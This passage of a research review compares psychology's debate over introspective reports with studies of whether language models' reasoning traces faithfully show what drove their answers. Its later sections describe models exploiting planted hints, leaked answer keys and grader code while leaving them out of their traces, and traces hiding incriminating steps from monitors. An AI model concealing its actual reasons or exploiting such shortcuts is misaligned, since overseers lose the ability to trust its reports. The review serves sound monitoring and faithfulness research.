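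Smith and Miller also objected to the statistical tests in several of the studies. They reanalysed the data from the job application and found what they considered clear evidence that people had access to their mental processes. The published correlations could easily hide such access, because each compares averages across readers for only five details. Suppose one reader favoured attractive applicants and knew it, while another was prejudiced against them and knew that too. Both would be right about themselves, but their reports would cancel out in the average, as would the real effects. The observer comparison shows that the readers as a group knew no more than the observers, but individual readers may have known more about themselves. Smith and Miller thought researchers should study under what conditions people have access, rather than whether they have it.

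More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* has defended the shoppers. It argues that the sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the decision process, and that they mistake reasoning about a decision, or recalling it later, for introspection. Suppose the shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right, and the last pair looked better made. A shopper who gave that as the reason for choosing them would be describing the decision correctly without knowing why the stockings looked that way.

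This is a fair defence of introspection in a narrow sense, but it gives up much of what people want from an explanation. The shopper's report is still inaccurate, because the four pairs were identical and the quality of the last one cannot have been what distinguished it. Anyone who believed the report would wrongly expect the shopper to choose the same pair after the experimenter had rearranged the table.

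### Ericsson and Simon's reply

Ericsson and Simon did not dispute most of the results. They argued that people had to infer their answers because the experimenters had asked for information that those people had never paid attention to.

One of their examples comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, in which people took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. The experimenters had first given some of them a dummy pill and told them it would cause palpitations and trembling, so that they would blame these symptoms on the pill and mind the shocks less. This group took four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks. Afterwards, the experimenter told each of them that they had taken more shock than average and asked why. A typical answer was that they had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed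 their symptoms to the pill.

Ericsson and Simon point out that someone taking electric shocks is not comparing themselves with people in another group, so they have no memory of a comparison to report. An experimenter can discover why the groups differed only by comparing the two groups' reports. Questions about what a person would have done in different circumstances have the same flaw. So did the question put to the Updike readers, who had to compare the extract with a version they had not read.

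Ericsson and Simon also thought that many of the questions came too late, after the relevant information had left short-term memory. This objection is weaker, because Nisbett and Wilson say that people in almost all the studies answered immediately, often within seconds, and the shoppers gave their reasons as soon as they announced their choice. The kind of question seems to have mattered more than the delay.

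The two sides also interpret an older experiment differently. In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier would walk past and casually brush a cord into motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said the moving cord had helped them. One of the others, a psychology professor, said he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees.

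Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. The people who did not remember the hint said the whole idea had come to them at once. On Ericsson and Simon's model, these people recognised the solution too quickly for any intermediate step to stay in short-term memory.

That would explain why people failed to mention the real hint, but some of them also credited a false one. Before giving the real hint, a swinging cord, Maier had shown these people a weight twirling on a cord, which he knew did not help anyone. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and the swinging cord had not. Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict this, since a weight on a cord looks like a good clue to a solution that involves tying a weight to a cord. Ericsson and Simon can account for it as well, since they accept that people fill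 gaps in their memory by inference, so the two theories differ little on this point.

The disputed studies were not designed to find out what people were attending to, and Ericsson and Simon admit that they could only speculate about it. Their reply shows that the results are compatible with their model, but not that the model is the correct explanation.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

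Most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerns groups, so it is hard to show that any particular person gave a false explanation. Some later experiments can show this for individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Gazzaniga's work with patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. He showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right. The patient then pointed to pictures of a chicken with one hand and a snow shovel with the other. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He gave this sensible reason without hesitation, although his left hemisphere had no information about the snow.

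People with ordinary brains do something similar when an experimenter secretly changes the outcome of their choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once on only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Counting every later sign of detection raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. The researchers call this effect choice blindness. People noticed no more often when the two women looked very different.

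People who missed the switch then explained choices they had not made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 13 per cent of their explanations cited something true only of the face they had rejected. One man who had picked a dark-haired woman said he loved blondes. Johansson and colleagues had independent raters compare these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. But some explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. These people had kept some memory of their real reason.

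Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, repeated the trick with 180 supermarket customers in Sweden, who tasted two jams and smelled two teas, picking a favourite from each pair. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn it over and offer the other product. When customers sampled this product and explained why they had chosen it, about 14 per cent noticed the switch immediately. Detection rose to 33.3 per cent for jam and 32.2 per cent for tea when the researchers included people who later claimed to have noticed and people who only remarked that the taste or smell seemed stronger or sweeter. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, people detected no more than half of the switches.

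To give customers a reason to care about their choice, Hall and colleagues promised half of them the product they chose as a gift. The promise made no difference to how often people detected switches for jam, and for tea the people promised a gift detected fewer, 19.6 per cent against 46.3 per cent for the others.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), presents choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many researchers had cited but none had developed into a programme of experiments. The method shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people usually make up their reasons, because explanations of real choices looked so much like explanations of choices people hadn't made. But people might simply describe whatever is attractive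 about the face they are shown. When the photos haven't been swapped, that is the face they chose, and the features they mention may be the ones that attracted them. The similarity therefore doesn't show that explanations of real choices are false, only that nobody can tell a true explanation from a false one by how it sounds.

### Where the two sides agree

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and currently sensing, and know more than an observer does about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They also accept that people can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon reply that, in their own model, these are exactly the things held in short-term memory, where people can report them.

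An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson's claimed to know how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson treat his claim as a mistake because it leaves unexplained how he remembered his uncle's surname. Ericsson and Simon consider his report a good one because it gives a step that was in his mind on the way to the answer. Both sides would accept that he had thought of his uncle, but they disagree about whether a series of such steps amounts to knowledge of the process. Ericsson and Simon say that awareness of ongoing processes is the only point on which the two accounts may conflict.

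Most of their evidence therefore concerns different kinds of report. Ericsson and Simon mainly defended reports of what people have in mind, made during a task or immediately afterwards, such as saying "315" in the middle of a multiplication. Nisbett and Wilson criticized people's answers to questions about why they did something or whether a particular thing had influenced them, such as saying that they chose the stockings for their quality. Only the second kind of report offers a theory about oneself, and both sides expect it to involve inference, at least when the person had not attended to the real cause.

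According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most psychologists and philosophers now accept a moderate version of Nisbett and Wilson's view, in which any advantage people have over observers in knowing what influenced them is smaller than most of us assume. It also notes continuing objections to the methods, including some from Newell and Shanks. Morris and colleagues often found that people's accounts of their choices were accurate, which suggests that the advantage can be real.

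The two kinds of report need different tests. An experimenter can test a claim about what influenced a person by varying the supposed influence and checking whether the person describes its effect better than a stranger would. Researchers now put hints in language models' prompts for a similar purpose. To test an intermediate step, the experimenter has to find out whether the person needed it to get the answer. A mistake in the 315 would change the product, but a shopper who changes their mind about why they liked the stockings has still chosen the same pair.

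## How far a model's trace resembles thinking aloud

A reasoning trace looks more like a think-aloud report than a retrospective one, because the model writes it piece by piece before the answer and isn't asked to explain itself. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should not read traces as thoughts, but still distinguishes them from explanations given afterwards, such as the tidied summaries that OpenAI sometimes showed users in place of o1's hidden traces. The paper cites Nisbett and Wilson on such explanations, which people give to teach or convince a listener and which may reveal little about the original thinking.

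A model's trace differs from thinking aloud in its relation to memory. When a person multiplying 17 by 45 says "315", the number is already in short-term memory and would be there if they kept quiet. That is why people who work silently usually solve about as many problems as people who think aloud. A model, however, may be unable to finish a long calculation without writing down its intermediate results. In Ericsson and Simon's scheme, thinking aloud only reports what the task has produced, but a model also uses its trace to carry out the task.

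### Why long reasoning has to go through the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that some tasks may force a model to reason in writing. Their argument depends on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. To produce each token, a transformer passes the tokens so far through a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the one below. Information can move up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. It cannot move from a high layer back down to a low one unless the model writes it as a token, which then enters at the bottom layer on the next pass. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can carry out must therefore go through the trace, which to that extent serves as working memory for the calculation rather than a report on it.

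Models also write out steps they could have worked out without writing. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud. They rely on this habit less than on limits in the model's design, because later training might remove the habit even if it could not remove the limits.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a measurement. They break a network's computation into simple operations and look for the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a machine can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. In general,

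$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \max_{P \in C} \text{Length}(P)$$

where $f$ is the function the network computes, $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model every token counts as readable, so it is the depth of the computation that produces a single token.

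For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, this depth is at most $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ on a text of $T$ tokens, or 4,490 at the maximum length. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit is 11,662. Doubling the length of a text adds only eight steps to the small model's limit. Generating text adds far more, because each new token requires another pass through the layers. With a trace of 1,000 tokens, the small model's limit for the whole chain rises above four million steps. These are upper bounds, and a model may use far fewer steps.

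### What a model can do without writing

Ericsson and Simon thought that a highly practised process leaves nothing in short-term memory for a person to report. A single pass through a network is a reasonable counterpart to such a process. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Before Claude answered "Austin", they found active features (internal patterns that they had linked to concepts) for Texas. When they replaced these with the features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so Claude had used an intermediate step that it never wrote. In another test, features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active before Claude began the line of verse that ended with that word.

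The text that models learn from has similar gaps. *Galactica* (2022), which describes a language model for science, points out that people write down the main steps of their reasoning and do the smaller ones in their heads. A model trained to continue such text has to get from one written step to the next by some internal means.

The comparison with practice is imperfect, though. People usually work through a skill step by step before it becomes automatic, whereas a model may never have written out what it does internally. The automatic processes that Ericsson and Simon had in mind also take only moments, while a recent model can do things internally that would take a person many minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, on tasks that it had to answer without a trace ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Astra probably succeeded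 half the time on tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the top of the scale, and the plausible range runs from 8 minutes to an hour. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need serial reasoning, where a trace should matter most. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

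Astra's design may be part of the reason. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of the model, running the text through some of the same layers more than once before producing a token. This lets a model take more steps in a row without writing. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. Their chief scientist also said that the depth of the company's current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as quoted in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026).

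If he is right, the limit on unwritten steps has hardly moved since 2023, but models can now do much harder tasks within it. A network's depth limits how many steps it can take in a row, but not how much it can do in parallel at each step or how good its methods are. So the argument from necessity still holds, but it covers fewer tasks as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

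### Necessary words can still mislead

A model might need its trace and still use words in its own sense, like the program that writes every Catalan number with ten added. Korbak and colleagues accept this, but they expect traces to be understandable because models first learn from human text and so tend to use words as people do. That expectation rests on how models are trained, and nothing in their layers guarantees it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that training a model to reason also rewards it for writing whatever helps solve the problem. They think this training has so far shaped traces less than human text has, but that a large increase in it could change that.

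Measures of opaque depth do not settle the matter either. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model learned to produce it from material that people can understand and nobody has since modified the model to treat it as a different type of data. Reinforcement learning does not affect the count, even when it makes the trace illegible in practice. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training begins, but the result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma produces intermediate drafts before its final text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot read those drafts, and 1.1 times if they can.

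A trace may also contain only part of the reasoning that mattered. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on a hard task, a model could write down harmless steps and do the incriminating ones internally. Such a trace would be unfaithful even though the answer depended on it.

A better answer also doesn't prove that the words had any meaning for the model. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved some algorithmic problems only when they first processed filler tokens, such as rows of dots. The dots contain no intermediate results, but they give the network more positions at which to compute.

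### Should anyone read a trace as thought?

Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling these tokens thoughts. Their best-known example is the word "aha" in a trace by DeepSeek's R1, which the company presented as a striking moment in training. A person who says "aha" reports a sudden change in their own mind. They argue that R1 has no such internal state to change, because each cycle differs from the last only by the addition of one token.

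That is a good reason not to picture a mind behind the text that suddenly sees the answer, but a weaker reason to think "aha" is uninformative. The pass that produced the word had the whole trace so far as input, and it may have computed that an earlier line was wrong, which would make "aha" more probable. The model may instead have copied a phrase that often appears at such points in human writing, and a reader can't tell from the word alone which happened.

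Kambhampati and colleagues also doubt that a longer trace means more effort. They trained networks to solve mazes by imitating the written record of a standard search algorithm, then tested them on mazes with no walls, which the algorithm can solve with very little computation. The networks often produced extremely long traces and still failed, and many ran out of room for more text. This is clear evidence against taking length as a measure of difficulty, at least on problems unlike the ones in training. It is weaker evidence about models trained on large amounts of human writing, because the maze networks had not learned how people ordinarily use words.

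Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace may work as an addition to the prompt, found through training, that makes a correct answer more likely. Such a trace would not need to make sense to anyone. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) similarly concludes that traces need not be meaningful if the only goal is to improve performance. Kambhampati and colleagues limit their claim to what a user can learn by reading a trace, and they allow that some passages will correspond to reasoning, though possibly by accident. But if an experimenter changes a number in a trace and the answer changes by exactly the amount the arithmetic requires, the model is using the number as a number, and it would be odd to call that an accident. Researchers have to establish for particular models and tasks whether the model uses a trace in line with its ordinary meaning.

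Barez and colleagues object instead that a network computes many things at once, while a trace can describe only one sequence of steps. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model might recall the answer as a fact, recognise 24 from the eight times table and compute the division, all in parallel. A trace that showed only long division would leave out most of this computation. A model can also reach the same answer by another route if one is removed. In their example, a model still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step 144 = 12 × 12 from its trace. They acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from small models.

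A trace cannot fully describe a model's computation, because the model computes in parallel. People cannot fully describe their thinking either, and Ericsson and Simon claimed only that speech could report what a person was attending to. Barez and colleagues require a trace only to identify the causes that mattered. Redundant routes to an answer are a bigger problem, because they let a model write a sensible step and then not use it. Barez and colleagues therefore consider a trace that affects the answer better than one that does not, but not necessarily faithful.

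### Asking a model how it added

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) still provides the most direct comparison between what a model did and what it said it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps, then claimed to have carried the one. According to Anthropic's summary, one path through the network estimated the sum's rough size while another worked out its last digit exactly. Combining the estimate with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

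Other models also use methods that nobody learns at school. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and proposes that they add by manipulating the helices. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a network that adds by computing remainders on several circles at once. For 6 + 8, it computes that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 10. These remainders also fit 4 and 24, so the network needs others to determine that the answer is 14.

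Anthropic suggests that Claude made the mistake because nothing in its training made its explanations of arithmetic match the way it does arithmetic. Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic internally, without such a guide.

This answer fails Nisbett and Wilson's test of whether a report shows more than a stranger would know, because anyone who had been to school could have given it without looking inside the network. It also resembles Ericsson and Simon's example of an adult who recalls that 3 and 4 make 7 and then claims to have counted up from 3. In both cases the process was over before the question came and left no steps to remember, so neither side in the psychologists' dispute would expect an accurate report.

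For the same reason, the addition study is poor evidence against traces that a model writes before its answer. Anthropic also examined some of these. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, its written steps matched what the researchers saw inside the model, including features for the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. Their method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, though, even on short prompts, so the calculation may still have taken place.

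### What models can report about themselves

A model's reports about itself are not always guesses. Researchers test this by finding the activity pattern for a concept, such as bread, adding it to the model's internal activations, and asking whether the model notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. The original study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), concluded that current models have "at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness".

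In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. When they injected a concept at the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection 53.9 per cent of the time, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9 per cent of cases at any layer. Neither model reported an injection in the control runs. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then makes up what it was, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. Even the detection result needs some caution, because at one setting where Qwen did well, the injection also led it to say in 29 per cent of cases that it felt as though it had hands.

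Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more evidence that a model can identify which concept was injected. A smaller Qwen model at first reported only 0.3 per cent of injections, but it reported 39.9 per cent after reading a document which argued that AI introspection is possible, with hardly any increase in false alarms. With nine possible concepts, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, up from 0.61, out of a maximum of about 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it anyway, so the model could answer correctly without noticing anything. Where models do detect injections, the later stages of training seem to produce the ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced it to a circuit that was absent from the base model,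 which had not been through those stages.

The most encouraging result concerns how accurately models report the reasons for their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each person had random preferences about five features, such as a liking for low ceilings, and the models saw only examples of choices. When asked how heavily each feature counted, the models gave answers that correlated at .54 and .50 with the weights their choices revealed. Without this training, the same models' answers correlated at only .10 and −.01. The untrained models are like Nisbett and Wilson's observer, who has only common sense to go on, and the trained models' reports were clearly more accurate. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to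 .74 and .75, including on choices that the examples did not cover. Plunkett and colleagues claim only that the reports were fairly accurate, not that the models introspected.

### Reactivity as a flaw and as an aim

Psychologists count reactivity, in which speaking aloud changes how a person thinks, as a flaw in a verbal report because they want people to think as they would in silence. A developer who wants faithful reasoning should hope that writing the trace does change how the model reaches its answers, because the developer wants the model to reason through the trace. If the model reaches its answers in the same way without a trace, the trace played no part in producing them. This contrast is an inference from the two literatures, and neither group of researchers was trying to establish it.

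A developer who rewards a trace is like a teacher who repeats Gagné and Smith's experiment in class. If pupils solve the Tower of Hanoi better when they state a reason for each move, it does not matter that stating reasons has changed how they think. But better performance does not show that the stated reasons were true. Even rows of dots, which give no reasons, can improve a model's performance.

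Suppose a model writes out its addition of 36 and 59 before answering. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. If it takes its answer from those digits, the explanation that was false when Claude gave it after answering is true here. An experimenter can test this by changing the carried 1 to a 2, which should change the answer to 105. If the answer stays at 95 and the model does not say that it has spotted a mistake, it is probably still adding by its internal routes, and the written steps are performed. Even a model that passes this test has to add 6 and 9 without writing out how, perhaps using remainders or a helix, just as a person multiplying 17 by 45 recalls that seven fives are 35.

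Requiring a model to follow steps that a person could read may also make it less accurate, if it already has a fast and accurate internal method. People who described a face likewise became worse at recognising it, because the description was a poor substitute for what they had seen. Where readable steps would lower accuracy, rewarding correct answers does not train the model to use its trace, and such cases will become more common as models learn to do more in a single pass.

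## Does the trace mention a cause that was planted

Nisbett and Wilson knew what had made more of their students say "Tide" because they had planted the cue themselves. Researchers can do the same with a language model by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the answer the hint favours, they know one thing that influenced it without having to observe how it reasons, and they can check whether the trace mentions the hint.

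Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models reasoning problems with a biasing feature in the prompt, such as sample answers that followed a positional pattern or a suggestion from a supposed expert, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The feature changed the models' answers, but the traces did not mention it. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that this rules out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. It reasons that if no trace mentions the bias, the traces are roughly constant while the answers vary. But a hint can change a trace without being mentioned in it, so the traces may not be constant.

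### Counting the mentions

Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's students, a model can answer the same question twice, once with the hint and once without. Young counts a hint as influential only if the answer changes and the new answer is the one hinted at. The score is then

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Some answers would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. If the switch had nothing to do with the hint, the trace has nothing to acknowledge. One can estimate how often this happens from the switches to options that nobody hinted at. Suppose each question has $n$ options, a share $p$ of answers switch to the hinted option, and a share $q$ switch to one of the $n-2$ remaining options. If chance switches fall evenly across the options, the hint caused only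 a fraction

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

of the switches in its favour, and the corrected rate is the raw rate divided by $\alpha$.

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. With the hint, 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to the other two, an average of 20 each. About 20 of the 200 would therefore have switched by chance, so $\alpha$ is 0.9. If 72 of the 200 traces acknowledge the hint, the raw rate is 36 per cent and the corrected rate is 72 out of 180, or 40 per cent.

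The correction assumes that models guess evenly, which they often do not. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without any hint. It got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. A model that has ruled out one or two options will often switch to the right answer without a hint. If the hint also points to that answer, a correction based on even guessing removes too few chance switches and makes the traces look less faithful than they are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also warns against treating a single run as definitive.

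### Hints and outcome rewards

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

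Traces mentioned some kinds of hint far more often than others. METR reports that in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the rate was 60 per cent when the hint was a professor's opinion and 0 per cent when it was grading code that gave away the answer. METR also found that the rates changed with how the prompt presented a hint, so these figures may reflect the wording as well as the type of hint.

Chen and colleagues also measured how outcome rewards affected the rate at which traces mentioned hints. Training on correct answers raised the rate modestly before it levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the traces mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. This may be because the reward encouraged models to use the hints but not to mention them.

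Young concludes that outcome-based training "actively decouples behavior from stated reasoning". The result doesn't quite show that, because the disclosure rate stayed below 2 per cent and may not have fallen. But the models used the hints more often, so the number of undisclosed uses must have grown.

### Twelve open models

In *Lie to Me*, Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, from nine families. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Five of the hints were text, and the sixth, which only reordered the options, seldom worked. With the text hints, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent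 for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its score in the study by Chen and colleagues. But Young's hints were more explicit, and one told the model to use the information. The judge used different criteria, and the provider may have updated R1. We therefore can't tell from the two scores whether R1's traces had improved.

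Young found almost no relation between a model's size and its rate, and argues that training method matters more. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs, the newer model did better than the older one. But the 12 models differ in data, design and training, so the comparison cannot show what caused the differences in rate.

Keyword searches also found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. Final answers omit most of a trace anyway, so the gap may not be specific to hints. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually miss the hint.

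### What counts as a mention

The results depend heavily on the method used to judge whether a trace acknowledges a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared methods on the same 10,276 cases. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer. In another, a pipeline counted any trace that matched one of 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", as an acknowledgement, then sent the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. The overall acknowledgement rate was 82.6 per cent with the pipeline and 69.7 per cent with Claude.

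| Hint | Influenced answers | Rate according to Claude | Rate according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

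The pipeline's and Claude's results differ most for the professor's opinion. In 883 of those cases only the pipeline detected an acknowledgement, and in 2 only Claude did. Suppose a trace mentions that a professor favours option B, but its argument for B is based entirely on chemistry. The pipeline would count the mention, but a judge looking for evidence that the answer depended on the professor's opinion might not. The mention could still give someone monitoring the model a reason to check the answer, but anyone trying to learn why the model chose B would get the wrong explanation from the trace.

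The choice of judge also affects which models look best. The pipeline ranked Qwen3.5-27B first, while Claude ranked it seventh. The two rankings correlate at only 0.67, although *Lie to Me* describes them as stable. Young did not have people label a sample of the traces, so neither judge's accuracy can be checked against human labels.

A model can reach a perfect score without getting better at reporting its reasons. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a wrapper in which a second model checks whether the explanation credits the hint. If it does not, the wrapper removes the hint and the model answers again. A deterministic model then gives the same answer it gave before the hint was added, so the case no longer counts as influenced. The only influenced cases left are those where the explanation credits the hint, so the score is 1. This may be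 a good way to keep undisclosed influences out of answers, but the score doesn't measure what the model would have reported without the wrapper.

### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

A planted cause can also be a document that contradicts what a model learned in training. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models 200 factual questions, each with a document that named a wrong answer. In one condition, the model answered the question before receiving the document. In another, the prompt included an instruction to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Sometimes the same model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in the other.

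The reasoning was very similar within these 71 pairs of opposite answers. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the pairs averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for explanations of unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked what Tsutomu Seki did and given a document that called him a politician. Both times, it wrote that he was a Japanese astronomer who had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught the guitar, but it partly accepted the document in one case and rejected it in the other.

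This is good evidence that the facts in the explanation did not determine which of the two answers the model gave, but weaker evidence that the explanation concealed what did. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which could have shown which source the model relied on. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so a model could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same facts.

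Jeripity Venkata suggests that readers ignore the argument and look at the model's stated confidence. On obscure questions, models rated their confidence higher when they had known the fact beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation, so a reader can learn little about a particular answer from the rating.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

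If a hint changes the answer and the trace leaves it out, the trace is not faithful. It doesn't follow that the trace is performed, because the hint may have changed the answer by changing the steps. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested this by swapping traces between prompts. Let $x$ be a question and $x_h$ the same question with a hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces the model writes for each. If $p$ is the probability that the model then gives the hinted answer, the hint's effects are

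$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[\,p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over questions. For the direct effect, the model sees the hint but gets the trace it wrote without it. For the indirect effect, the hint is gone and only the trace it produced remains. If the probability is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with the hint alone and 0.35 with the hinted trace alone, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.25.

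Zaman and Srivastava applied this to traces that had not mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models they tested, on all three sets of questions. When the hint was a data tag containing the answer, it mostly affected the model's answer directly rather than through the trace. In the larger Qwen-3-32B, the traces produced with this tag made the hinted answer less likely, so the hint cannot have worked through them.

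Their method of finding unmentioned hints was poor. Only 36 per cent of the traces their judge marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and it missed more than two-thirds of real mentions. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, avoided this problem by picking the traces by hand. They chose 40 questions on which a hint made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer, and found one trace for each that gave this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times from the first sentence of each trace, 100 times from the first two, and so on.

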